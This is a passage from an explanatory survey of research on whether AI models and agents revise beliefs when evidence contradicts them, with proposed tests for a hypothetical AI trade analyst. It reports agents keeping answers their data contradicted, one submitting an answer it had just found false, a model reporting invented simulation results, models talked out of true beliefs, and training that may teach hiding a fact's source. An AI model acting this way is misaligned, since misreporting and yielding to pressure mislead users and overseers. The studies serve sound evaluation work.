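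This result is weaker evidence of open-mindedness than it first seems. When the researchers gave the untrained model a search result describing the false world, it moved about as far towards the falsehood, for most kinds of claim, as the trained models had moved towards the truth. The same account had the least effect in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), more when a confident user supplied it, and the most when it came from a search. Trusting some sources more than others is reasonable, but in these models one unfamiliar document overrode well-supported beliefs.

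All 24 implanted beliefs were isolated facts, while a framework applies to far more questions. Still, "economic interest explains what governments do" is much more plausible than an inverse cube law of gravity, and no single search result could refute it. It would probably be among the easier viewpoints to implant and the harder ones to remove.

### False facts in the prompt

Training a separate model for each claim is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in the tag before its document. They tested the model on facts it had never seen, and counted an answer as belief only if it agreed with the fact and did not mention the prompt as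 the source.

On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. On questions that required reasoning from the fact, the new model did nearly as well as models trained on that one fact. The exception was questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, where it tended to cite the prompt.

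The new model was weaker under push-back, which was tested by having a user ask about the fact, then say that it contradicts reliable sources, and finally claim to have checked authoritative references that state the opposite. It held out better than an ordinary prompted model but gave in more often than models trained on the single fact. To look for signs that the model was treating the fact as false, Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly its internal activity pointed towards words such as "wrong" and "incorrect". The original model showed such signs when given a false fact, but the new one did not. So when a model gives in to a user, that is weak evidence that it disbelieved the claim all along.

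Further training that rewarded the model for never mentioning the tag raised the belief rate again. But Sutradhar and Roger admit that this training may have taught the model to hide where it got the fact without making it believe the fact more.

The results suggest that a framework assigned by an ordinary prompt will influence the trade analyst's work, but that the analyst may abandon it when challenged. If a user complains about its economic explanations, it may quickly retract them. This could be mistaken for open-mindedness, even if the complaint gave no reason to think the explanations were wrong.

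### Giving in to pressure and responding to evidence

Models can give up well-supported beliefs just as easily. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of five such beliefs: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. None of their challenges contained evidence on these subjects. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that the model had only learned patterns from data it couldn't check, and so had no right to be certain of anything. When a model conceded part of this, the researchers used the concession against it.

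All eight models tested in October 2025 gave in on every claim, typically within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model replied that the Earth is flat after being urged to be vulnerable and take a risk. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026 resisted the appeals to friendship and pointed out the manipulation, but the researchers eventually found an argument that worked on each of them. The most resistant models gave in only after the researchers started criticising the models' way of arguing.

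This shows that the models can fail, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any of them, even if it only suspended judgment and did not endorse the false claim. They excluded answers that a model openly presented as hypothetical, but could not rule out that some models were role-playing without saying so. They did not try the same conversations on people.

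By Bayes' rule, these challenges should have changed nothing. Whether the Earth is round or flat, someone can tell a model that it merely repeats its training data, so the remark is equally likely either way. The table compares such a remark with two other things the trade analyst might encounter. As in the opening example, the analyst starts 99% sure that the explanation is economic interest, and the only alternative is rivalry with the neighbour. The last row is the ban from that example, and the likelihoods in the other rows are invented.

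| What the analyst encounters | Likelihood under economic interest | Likelihood under rivalry | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You only say that because of your training." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99% |
| "I work at the ministry, and it was about the border." | 0.1 | 0.4 | 96% |
| The ban on the neighbour's component | 0.05 | 0.5 | 91% |

The second row is testimony, which falls between pressure and evidence. The person may be lying or mistaken, but someone at the ministry is more likely to say this if it is true, so the analyst should change its confidence slightly. If the same person repeats it four more times, the analyst learns almost nothing and should stay near 96%. If the analyst counted each repetition as independent evidence, its confidence would fall to 9%. The push-back in Sutradhar and Roger's test is also testimony, because the user claims to have checked the references but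 never says what they contain.

An analyst can therefore give in to pressure and still be closed to evidence. It might drop its economic-interest explanation when a user sounds annoyed, then return to it in the next conversation and explain away the component ban. That retraction would not make its theory falsifiable, because the analyst was responding to the user's mood and not to anything the government did. Resistance is also ambiguous. The February 2026 models that held out longest may have become better at recognising empty arguments, or they may have become harder to persuade by any means. None of the challenges contained evidence about the claims, so the results fit both explanations.

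## Whether AI agents follow evidence that contradicts what they know

To find out how a model responds to evidence, researchers have to change only the evidence. Most of the studies here do this with AI agents for science, which are language models that repeatedly write code, run it on a dataset and read the output until they can answer a question.

Developers usually test such an agent by comparing its final answer with a fixed key. They take a high score as a sign that the agent can analyse data, but it may already have known the answers. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, checked this on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about published findings in cell biology. Each question comes with a dataset recording how active each gene is in each of many individual cells. Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without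 it.

Already knowing the answer is a problem only if the agent would give that answer whatever the data showed, as an analyst with a fixed framework would.

### Intact, withdrawn and reversed evidence

For each question, Zhang and Li registered in advance a statistic that settles it. If the question asks which gene marks a certain type of cell, the statistic is a gene's average activity in that type minus its average activity in all other cells, and the data support whichever gene has the largest difference. They then made three altered versions of the data:

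- **Intact:** they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the evidence as it was.
- **Withdrawn:** they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene.
- **Reversed:** they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes. This is an evidence flip.

Zhang and Li recomputed the statistic on every altered file and accepted a version only if the result came out as intended. A single statistic could settle only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions, and they dropped four of those because even the original data did not support the official answer, leaving 18.

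They also had to remove clues that they had swapped something. During development, one agent worked this out from a file name stored inside a compressed file. They then ran every file, including the originals, through the same program to erase such traces.

### The missing PECAM1 gene

One question asks which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark's rules give that answer full marks.

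The reversed version swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a gene that normally marks muscle stem cells. The table gives all 16 runs on this question. Biomni, a biomedical agent, used Claude Sonnet 5 as its model here.

| Agent | Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning that the data did not support an answer | PAX7 |
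| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 each | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Biomni | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

The two GPT-5.6 Terra runs that followed the swap had still picked PECAM1 after it was deleted, probably by ruling out the other three genes, which are well-known markers of other cells.

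### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the three responses into one measure. Let *O* be the original data, *W* the withdrawn version and *R* the reversed version, and let *a* be the agent's answer on each. The official answer is *k*, and the answer that the reversed data support is *r*. Then:

evidence-grounded accuracy = probability that *a*(*O*) = *k*, and *a*(*R*) = *r*, and either *a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*O*) or the agent says that *W* does not support an answer

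On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs were accurate, but only the three by Claude Haiku 4.5 met every condition, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 19%. The measure doesn't penalize an agent for knowing biology, provided the agent responds when the evidence changes. When evidence is withdrawn, even a new guess counts as a response. Under a stricter version, which requires the agent to say that the data are insufficient to answer the question, every agent in the study scored between 17% and 28%.

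Zhang and Li prove that reading the transcript of a run cannot show whether the agent used the data. For any run on the original data, two different agents could produce exactly the same code, output and reasoning, yet only one would change its answer if given the reversed data. Anyone who sees only the original run has to grade them equally. Even a careful analysis in the transcript does not help, because both agents would have written it. The forecasting test that ignorant experts cannot game relied on the same idea, since its result depended on what a forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently.

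### How often the agents followed the data

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

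The three Claude models in the first rows averaged 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy, compared with their 95% accuracy. Random variation explains little of this gap, because the models gave the same answer to the original and intact versions 98% of the time. Two runs on the same file agreed equally often.

After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude models still earned 77% of the marks. The models said in only 35% of these runs that the data did not determine the answer, and in most of those they gave the official answer anyway. The questions had no option for "can't tell". When Zhang and Li added one, the models never chose it on the original data but chose it in 57% of the runs with the evidence withdrawn, where their marks fell to 31%. So the lack of this option caused a good part of the models' apparent failure to follow the evidence.

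The lack of a "can't tell" option explains less of the models' behavior on the reversed data, which do support one of the options. The Claude models followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%. When a "can't tell" option was added, they still kept the official answer in 21%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent and the most responsive to evidence, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered everything correctly and had the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy. Biomni doesn't fit this pattern, since it also answered everything correctly but had the second-highest evidence-grounded accuracy. With only six agents, the pattern could be due to chance. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 18 questions. For example, the 95% interval for how often Claude Sonnet 5 followed reversals runs from 30% to 74%.

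The Claude models' stated confidence was little warning of their errors on the reversed data. On the original data, their confidence averaged 90% and they were right 95% of the time, so comparing the two figures would not have revealed a problem. On the reversed data, their confidence still averaged 77%, but they gave the answer supported by the data in only 61% of cases.

Zhang and Li also had a language model grade the transcripts of the agents' work, giving it the official answer, as benchmarks normally do. It nearly always ranked runs that ignored the reversed data above runs that followed them, which is understandable because it had not been told that the data were altered. When the researchers told the same model that matching the official answer was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, it ranked the run that followed the data higher about 83% of the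 time.

### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might fail to follow reversed data because it analyses data badly, or because it favours what it already knows over the data. To separate these causes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data with a meaningless code. The numbers stayed the same, and the statistic supported the same options as before. The table gives the combined results of the three Claude models.

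| | Real gene names | Hidden gene names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Kept the official answer on reversed data | 36% | 4% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With the names hidden, the models could no longer answer from memory, and without data they scored 27%, which was close to guessing. Their accuracy with data hardly fell, so they could still analyse it. They now followed nearly every reversal. The two GPT models changed in the same way, from 53% each to 93% and 87%. These agents could read the reversed data all along, but with real names they often did not act on it.

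If knowing the answer keeps an agent from following the data, it should follow fewer reversals on questions it can answer without data. The Claude models instead followed more, 62% when their no-data answer had been right and 57% when it had been wrong. But these two groups contain different questions, which may differ in other ways, whereas the hidden-name experiment compares each question with itself.

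Zhang and Li also tried four invented problems in statistical genetics, where memory offers little help. The Claude models' answers changed correctly with the reversed data 53% of the time, but even two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time. The models were imprecise on these problems, and there was no sign that they kept an old answer despite the reversed data.

Learned expectations also affect how models read pictures. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models on edited images that break a familiar expectation. Across many models and subjects, most wrong answers matched the expectation, and counting questions were the worst affected. The main test stated the usual expectation, which may have encouraged these errors.

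### Whether the agents were right to distrust the data

Someone with a well-founded belief should trust contrary evidence less, as the reader who was 90% sure of deterrence did. A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked blood vessels would suspect mixed-up labels before doubting the textbooks. Some agents reasoned this way openly. Zhang and Li altered data so that RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, appeared active in cones instead of rods. Claude Sonnet 5 found RHO far more active in cones, decided that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". This run counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy, even though the model told the user exactly what it had done and why.

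Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the official answer, it never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells, only slightly more often, 67% of the time. If agents had kept the official answer mainly because they distrusted absurd data, they should have followed nearly all of these ordinary reversals.

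This reply is convincing for the silent runs, because a scientist who rejects a measurement is expected to say so. But each agent also had to state how far the data supported its answer, and a user who read those statements would have had some warning. Only 13% of the runs that kept the official answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal.

The PECAM1 question is about which marker researchers "used", a fact about a published study that stays true even if someone later alters the file. An agent that answers from memory has therefore arguably answered the question as worded. This counts against calling these agents irrational, but the benchmark score still isn't evidence that they analysed the data.

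### Altered laws of nature

Simulated physics avoids the difficulty because no published study can answer a question about the simulated world. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) paired real scientific laws with altered versions that had, for example, different exponents or extra interactions between quantities. An agent then had to investigate a simulated world that obeyed either the real law or the altered one.

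In one form of the task, the agent saw both the real law and the altered one and had to find out which held. With laws taken from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra made accurate predictions in more than 95% of cases after a single experiment, whichever law was true. When it could see both laws, it readily gave up the real one if an experiment favoured the altered one.

In the other form, the agent saw no formulas and had to find the law from four observations. For classic laws, nine models recovered the exact formula in 59% of cases on average when the real law held, and in no cases when the altered law held. Memory may have overridden the evidence, or an unfamiliar formula may be harder to pin down from four observations. The success rate also fell from 21% to 9% when the altered law was one published after the models' training, which they are unlikely to have memorised. Zhao and colleagues add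 that powerful models tend to fit the observations with a polynomial. A model that does this is following the data, even if it never finds the right formula.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 118 simulated worlds and let models choose their own experiments in them. Each world ran on a published formula whose structure had been changed, usually by adding terms. In the world based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all 14 models recovered the published formula, but none found the complete changed formula. GPT-6 did best overall, finding the complete changed formula in 42% of worlds.

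Huang and colleagues also checked which published formulas the models had memorized. On average, models recovered the whole law 12–13% of the time, whether all of them had memorized the published formula or none had. Memorization made the published part much easier to find but had no visible effect on finding the rest. If remembering a formula usually stopped models from looking further, they should have recovered the whole law less often when they had memorized the published part.

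The models in both studies resemble the learner who allowed a coin only two possible biases. One experiment can be enough when someone has put the right hypothesis on the list, but otherwise the model has to think of it itself.

### What the agents' reasoning looked like

Zhang and Li judged agents by their answers alone. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, also examined the reasoning. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, which included running molecular simulations and identifying unknown metal ions in a solution. For a smaller sample of 626 transcripts, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and link related steps. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 26%, contrary evidence led it to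 revise a hypothesis.

In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed evidence against its answer and then dismissed it. It was identifying a molecule and had proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors. Simulation error was an auxiliary hypothesis, and the agent did nothing to test it.

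The 68% is the share of transcripts with at least one unused piece of evidence, so agents that collect more evidence will have more such transcripts. An agent that collected 22 results in each run and used 95% of them would still leave at least one unused in 68% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used its tools most, left evidence unused in 81% of transcripts, compared with 35% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

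The 26% is a share of all transcripts, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it does not mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations. Comparing it with the transcripts that left a contradiction unresolved is more informative.

| Model | Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | Left a contradiction unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 23% |
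| GPT-4o | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 8% |

A transcript can count in both columns. By these figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its views more often than it let a contradiction stand. However, another passage in the paper's appendix gives conflicting rates of revision after contrary evidence, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o.

The labels deserve some caution too. Three experts agreed with 95.7% of them in a sample of 25 transcripts, but they reviewed labels that the model had already written, which is easier than labelling from scratch. The model had also produced some of the transcripts it labelled.

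GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025. Newer models may well behave differently, since Ríos-García and colleagues found that success depended far more on the model than on the software around it. But they may still need prompting to revise a belief openly. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that explicit belief revision did not emerge from planning alone in its runs, and proposes a protocol that makes agents record their hypotheses.

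### Exact updating on invented proteins

Other experiments show models revising their beliefs perfectly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify proteins that do not exist, so the models had no memories of them to draw on. The prompt gave a prior for each possible protein and the probability of each measurement for each protein. The model then received some measurements and had to state the posteriors.

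In a small example there are four proteins, each with a prior of 25%, and one measurement comes out at −1.47. The likelihoods, here given as densities, are 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for one called Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The priors are equal and cancel out, so the posterior for Xylocorein is:

0.354 ÷ (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 0.643 when it had to reply at once. When it could reason first, it worked through the formula and answered 0.967. In the full experiments, with eight proteins and up to six measurements, reasoning models came very close to the exact posteriors, and their mistakes were arithmetic slips.

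Harder versions of the problem had no exact formula, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on them without tools. It recognised that it needed a simulation, could not run one, and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it approximated by hand and gave two proteins a probability of zero, although their true posteriors were 16% and 26%. Later measurements could not have corrected this, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right posteriors.

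Filbry and colleagues also had the models play twenty questions about animals, in which they had to supply the likelihoods themselves. Reasoning helped again, but less. The best model's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its own stated likelihoods for about ten questions.

The models' probabilities were far more coherent within one conversation than across several. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted one another. Within one conversation, Gemma 4 31B's answers contradicted one another in only one of 30 scenarios. Anyone comparing an agent's confidence before and after a piece of evidence should therefore ask for both figures in the same conversation.

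### How a model can update correctly and still ignore the data

The contrast between these studies probably comes from their tasks, because the prompt about the invented proteins supplied every number that Bayes' rule needs. The age of the models cannot explain it. Zhang and Li's agents used newer and stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Pro but still kept many answers that the data contradicted.

An agent that opens the reversed PECAM1 file has to supply those numbers itself. Suppose it is 99% sure that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells and considers PAX7 the only alternative. If PAX7 were the marker, a file like this would be 95% likely. If PECAM1 were, the file would look like this only if someone had mixed up the labels. If the agent puts the chance of a mix-up at 1 in 1,000, its confidence in PECAM1 should fall to 9%. If it puts the chance at 1 in 20, its confidence should fall only to 84%.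 Both results follow from Bayes' rule, and nothing in the task shows which chance is right. An agent that updates correctly can therefore still keep its old answer by assuming a high enough error rate.

An agent may also never calculate how much the evidence should change its belief. Filbry and colleagues asked for posteriors, so the models computed them. Zhang and Li asked a biology question, which a model can answer from memory without checking what it knows against the file. The hidden-name experiment is the best evidence that models can follow data that contradicts what they know but sometimes fail to, since the same models followed the same reversed numbers 93% of the time under one set of names and 58% under another.

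### Knowledge that works like a framework

Nobody deliberately gave these agents an explanatory framework. In many runs, though, their ordinary knowledge, most of it true, determined the answer before the data could, as a framework would. That knowledge was at most a strong commitment, since the Claude models followed most of the reversals.

An assigned framework may be harder to keep out of an agent's reasoning than knowledge of a specific gene. Hiding the name PECAM1 keeps an agent from using what it knows about that gene, but an agent can apply the theory that economic interest explains what governments do without knowing any names. An AI trade analyst that read only that Country A had taxed Product B could still suppose that some producer in Country A stood to gain.

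Reversing the evidence is also harder for a question like why a government imposed a tariff, because no agreed statistic settles it. Zhang and Li could use only questions that a single statistic settles, and they knew which answer the reversed data supported for each one. If a researcher altered the trade figures to show that steelmakers lost money from the tariff, the analyst could attribute the tariff to carmakers instead, and its explanation would still be economic.

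## Tests that show when a framework is overriding the evidence

Evidence flips don't suit a question like why a government imposed a tariff, but the shipping company can test its analyst in other ways. It can question the analyst before the outcome, run as many copies as it likes, and keep everything the analyst writes. The six tests below use these advantages. Researchers have already tried some on AI systems. The others come from statistics, and applying them to a language model is still a proposal.

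### Predictions made before the evidence

Before each month, the company asks the analyst to write down how probable each outcome is if economic interest drives trade policy, and how probable it is if rivalry with the neighbour does. The analyst also lists the outcomes that economic interest practically rules out. It might give the ban on the neighbour's component a probability of 5% under economic interest and 50% under rivalry. If the ban comes, the company applies Bayes' rule to those figures. The analyst may still find an importer who profited from the shortage, but it can't use that discovery to raise the 5% to 50%.

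The company can also measure how much the analyst relies on hindsight. It tells one copy of the analyst that the government restricted steel last month and another copy that it did not, then asks each how likely economic interest had made the outcome it was told about. If the copies answer 80% and 75%, which add up to 155% rather than 100%, the analyst is making Adler's mistake.

An outcome that the framework forbids is useful as a test only if the company could recognise it and a rival theory makes it reasonably likely. "A tariff from which nobody profits" is useless, because somebody always profits from a tariff. "A ban that idles domestic factories and protects no domestic firm" is a much better test.

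The prediction must also follow from the framework. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that checks for this. One AI agent chooses a test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the columns in a dataset. A language model then judges whether the test bears on the hypothesis and discards it if it doesn't. A second agent runs the remaining tests on the data. To find out how often POPPER supported false hypotheses, the researchers shuffled the columns so that no real relationships were left. For hypotheses about which genes regulate interleukin-2, an immune protein, POPPER wrongly supported 8% with the relevance check and 34% without it. A trade analyst could make the same mistake by predicting something likely on any theory, such as more tariffs in a recession, and counting its success as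 support for an economic-interest explanation.

Recording predictions in advance exposes explanations that would fit any outcome and excuses made afterward, but it does not show whether the analyst has given its framework a prior probability of 1. An analyst that is certain the economic-interest framework is correct can honestly record a 5% chance of the component ban, see the ban happen, and remain certain.

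### What the opposite outcome would show

Suppose the analyst is 60% sure that economic interest explains this government's trade policy. The company asks how sure the analyst would be if the government imposed a steel tariff next month, and how sure if it didn't. The analyst answers 70% with a tariff, because steelmakers would have won protection, and 65% without one, because carmakers would have kept their cheap steel.

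These answers contradict the 60%, because they break the averaging rule that applied to the ministry's denial. For the tariff, the rule is:

prior = chance of a tariff × posterior after a tariff + chance of no tariff × posterior after no tariff

The first product is the probability that the framework is true and a tariff comes. The second is the probability that the framework is true and no tariff comes. Together they cover every case in which the framework is true, so they add up to the prior. A weighted average of 70% and 65% lies between the two, so it can't be 60%, however likely a tariff is. An analyst that knows it will be at least 65% sure next month should be at least 65% sure today.

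Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested language models on this rule and nine others in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They asked for each probability in a separate query and counted a failure only if the error was at least as serious as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the averaging rule in 45% to 69% of cases, depending on the set of questions and the measure of error.

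Those were forecasts of events, not degrees of confidence in a theory, and many of the failures may have been random. Filbry and colleagues also found that models contradict themselves far more across conversations than within one. But if the company asks all the questions in one conversation, the analyst could work out which last figure would make its answers consistent. The company can instead put each question to many separate copies and average the answers. Random errors should then mostly cancel, but if the analyst treats every outcome as support, its posteriors will still average above its prior.

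Obeying the averaging rule does not make a forecaster accurate, since one that answers 50% to everything obeys it perfectly. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues compared, the correlation between violations of the rule and Brier scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. The correlations were higher, from 0.69 to 0.92, for a related rule, that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to fit one rule, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

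So does an analyst with a prior of 1, which would be 100% sure after either outcome. The company can still detect this by asking about enough outcomes, including some, like the component ban, that a rival theory strongly predicts. If no outcome on a long list would change the analyst's confidence by even one percentage point, its framework is fixed for practical purposes. The company should also compare what the analyst said it would conclude with what it actually concludes once the outcome is known.

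### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the averaging rule into a test that needs no correct answers, by checking whether a model's current belief predicts which way the belief will move. They collect a model's belief before and after some reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = *a* + *M* × prior belief + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. The usual least-squares formula gives it, with each sum running over the questions:

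*M* = Σ (change − average change) × (prior − average prior) ÷ Σ (prior − average prior)²

Bayes' rule leads us to expect a score of zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which is called belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1 and no drift at 50%, a belief of 80% rises to 83% in one step of reasoning and a belief of 20% falls to 17%. If this continued for five steps, the 80% would become 98%. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise.

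The experiments used six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Each was tested in three domains with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue only for its existing belief. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations gave positive scores. All three exceptions were paper reviews by models told to argue for their existing belief.

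| Domain | What the models judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.037 |
| Paper review | Whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper | 0.086 |
| Disputed opinions | Statements from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments | 0.103 |

Asking for critical thinking barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. Having two copies of a model debate helped more, at least in forecasting, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

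In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. At a Martingale Score of zero, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and at 0.04 it was worse. The researchers did not establish such a link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard. The link in forecasting is a correlation across setups, so it does not prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

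To apply the test, the company could take 200 past government decisions, ask the analyst how likely it is that economic interest explains each one, let it reason or read more, and ask again. A clearly positive slope would mean the analyst was strengthening whatever opinion it began with.

An analyst can easily get a slope of exactly zero for the wrong reason. If it never changes its mind, its change is zero on every question, so the slope is zero too. The slope is also zero if its confidence in economic interest rises by 5 percentage points after every case, because the rise does not depend on its starting confidence. The company should also check the average change, which would expose this second problem.

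It is also unclear whether the published scores measure the beliefs of the model being tested or those of the judge model. The judge, normally GPT-4o, read each reasoning text and supplied the probabilities, with instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. If a model's belief is fixed before it starts writing and it then argues only one side, the judge may give that side a higher probability with each paragraph even though the model's own belief never changed. Two human raters agreed well with the judge, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they were doing the same task, so their agreement does not show whether the scores match what the model believes.

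### Noisy readings and overreaction

Even an accurate judge makes small errors, and these push the score below zero. If a reading of the prior is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have retreated. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of the effect. For a perfectly rational agent, the expected slope is:

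− variance of the reading errors ÷ (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the reading errors)

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and reading errors have a standard deviation of 5, the slope is −0.0025 ÷ 0.0425, or about −0.06. This is as large as many of the published scores but has the opposite sign. Independent errors therefore can't explain the 51 positive scores, and may have made the measured entrenchment too low.

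The correction uses the reading from one step earlier, because that reading's error does not affect the measured change from the current step to the next. It divides the covariance between the earlier reading and that change by the covariance between the earlier and current readings. In simulations of a rational agent, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, which may not hold if one judge provides the readings for all the steps at once.

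With this correction, Akke and colleagues found that five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all overreacted to incoming results, the reverse of entrenchment. The models chose successive batches of experiments, such as which ingredients and temperatures to try in a chemical reaction. A judge used the models' reasoning to estimate how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best recipe. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. This happened even when the researchers disguised the chemistry as a choice among cars, trees and animals.

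The two studies probably differ because the earlier one mostly followed models as they reasoned without new evidence, while the later one gave them new measurements at every step. A trade analyst might do both, growing more sure of its opinion as it reasons and overreacting when a new figure comes in, so the company should score the two situations separately. A model that overreacts to new data may still not be open to new theories. In 92% of their reasoning texts, the models in the chemistry study said they wanted to explore, but they kept choosing experiments close to those they already had.

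### Whether the framework could have produced the record

A predictive check tests whether the data would be surprising if the framework were true. The tester chooses a feature of the record, then calculates how often the framework would produce a value at least as extreme as the observed one.

Suppose an analyst treats months as independent and gives each a 50% chance of a restriction. In a record of 31 months, 15 had restrictions, and 24 of the last 30 matched the month before. The number of restrictions fits the framework, but independent months would produce 24 or more matches only about once in 1,400 such records. This is strong evidence against the framework, and the company can find it without a rival theory.

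If a language model's framework is stated in words, the company could ask the model for several hundred invented histories of a country whose trade policy follows only economic interest. It could then check whether restrictions cluster after border clashes more, or hurt domestic producers more often, in the real record than in the invented histories. The company should hide the real names, or the model may reproduce information about the real government. This test is a proposal for language models, though statisticians do the equivalent with ordinary statistical models.

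The check finds a wrong framework only if the analyst picks a feature that the framework gets wrong, but trying many features creates false alarms. With 20 unrelated features and a 5% threshold for each, a true framework would fail at least one check 64% of the time. A framework can also pass because it is vague. If the analyst's invented histories include every pattern a government could produce, no real pattern will look surprising.

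Testing too often also causes false alarms. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, point out that the usual tests are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance. A company that repeated a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in a growing record, and stopped at the first failure, would reject a correct framework about 19% of the time. For weather forecasts, Arnold and colleagues use a measure of evidence that allows continual checking and works like a running bet against the claim that the forecasts are calibrated.

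### A rival that bets

The company gives a rival model an imaginary dollar and lets it bet against the analyst every month, at odds that the analyst's own forecast makes fair. After each outcome, the rival's money changes by a simple rule:

new stake = old stake × rival's probability for what happened ÷ analyst's probability for what happened

If the analyst's probabilities are right, the rival can't expect to gain. Suppose it plans to stop as soon as it reaches $20. Its expected wealth is at least $20 times its chance of getting there, and can't exceed $1, so that chance is at most 1 in 20, however long it plays. This limit is called Ville's inequality. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Jean Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who tries to win a casino's whole capital will probably go broke first. *Bits per Spike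 as a Betting Game* (2026) uses the same inequality to compare models of nerve-cell activity.

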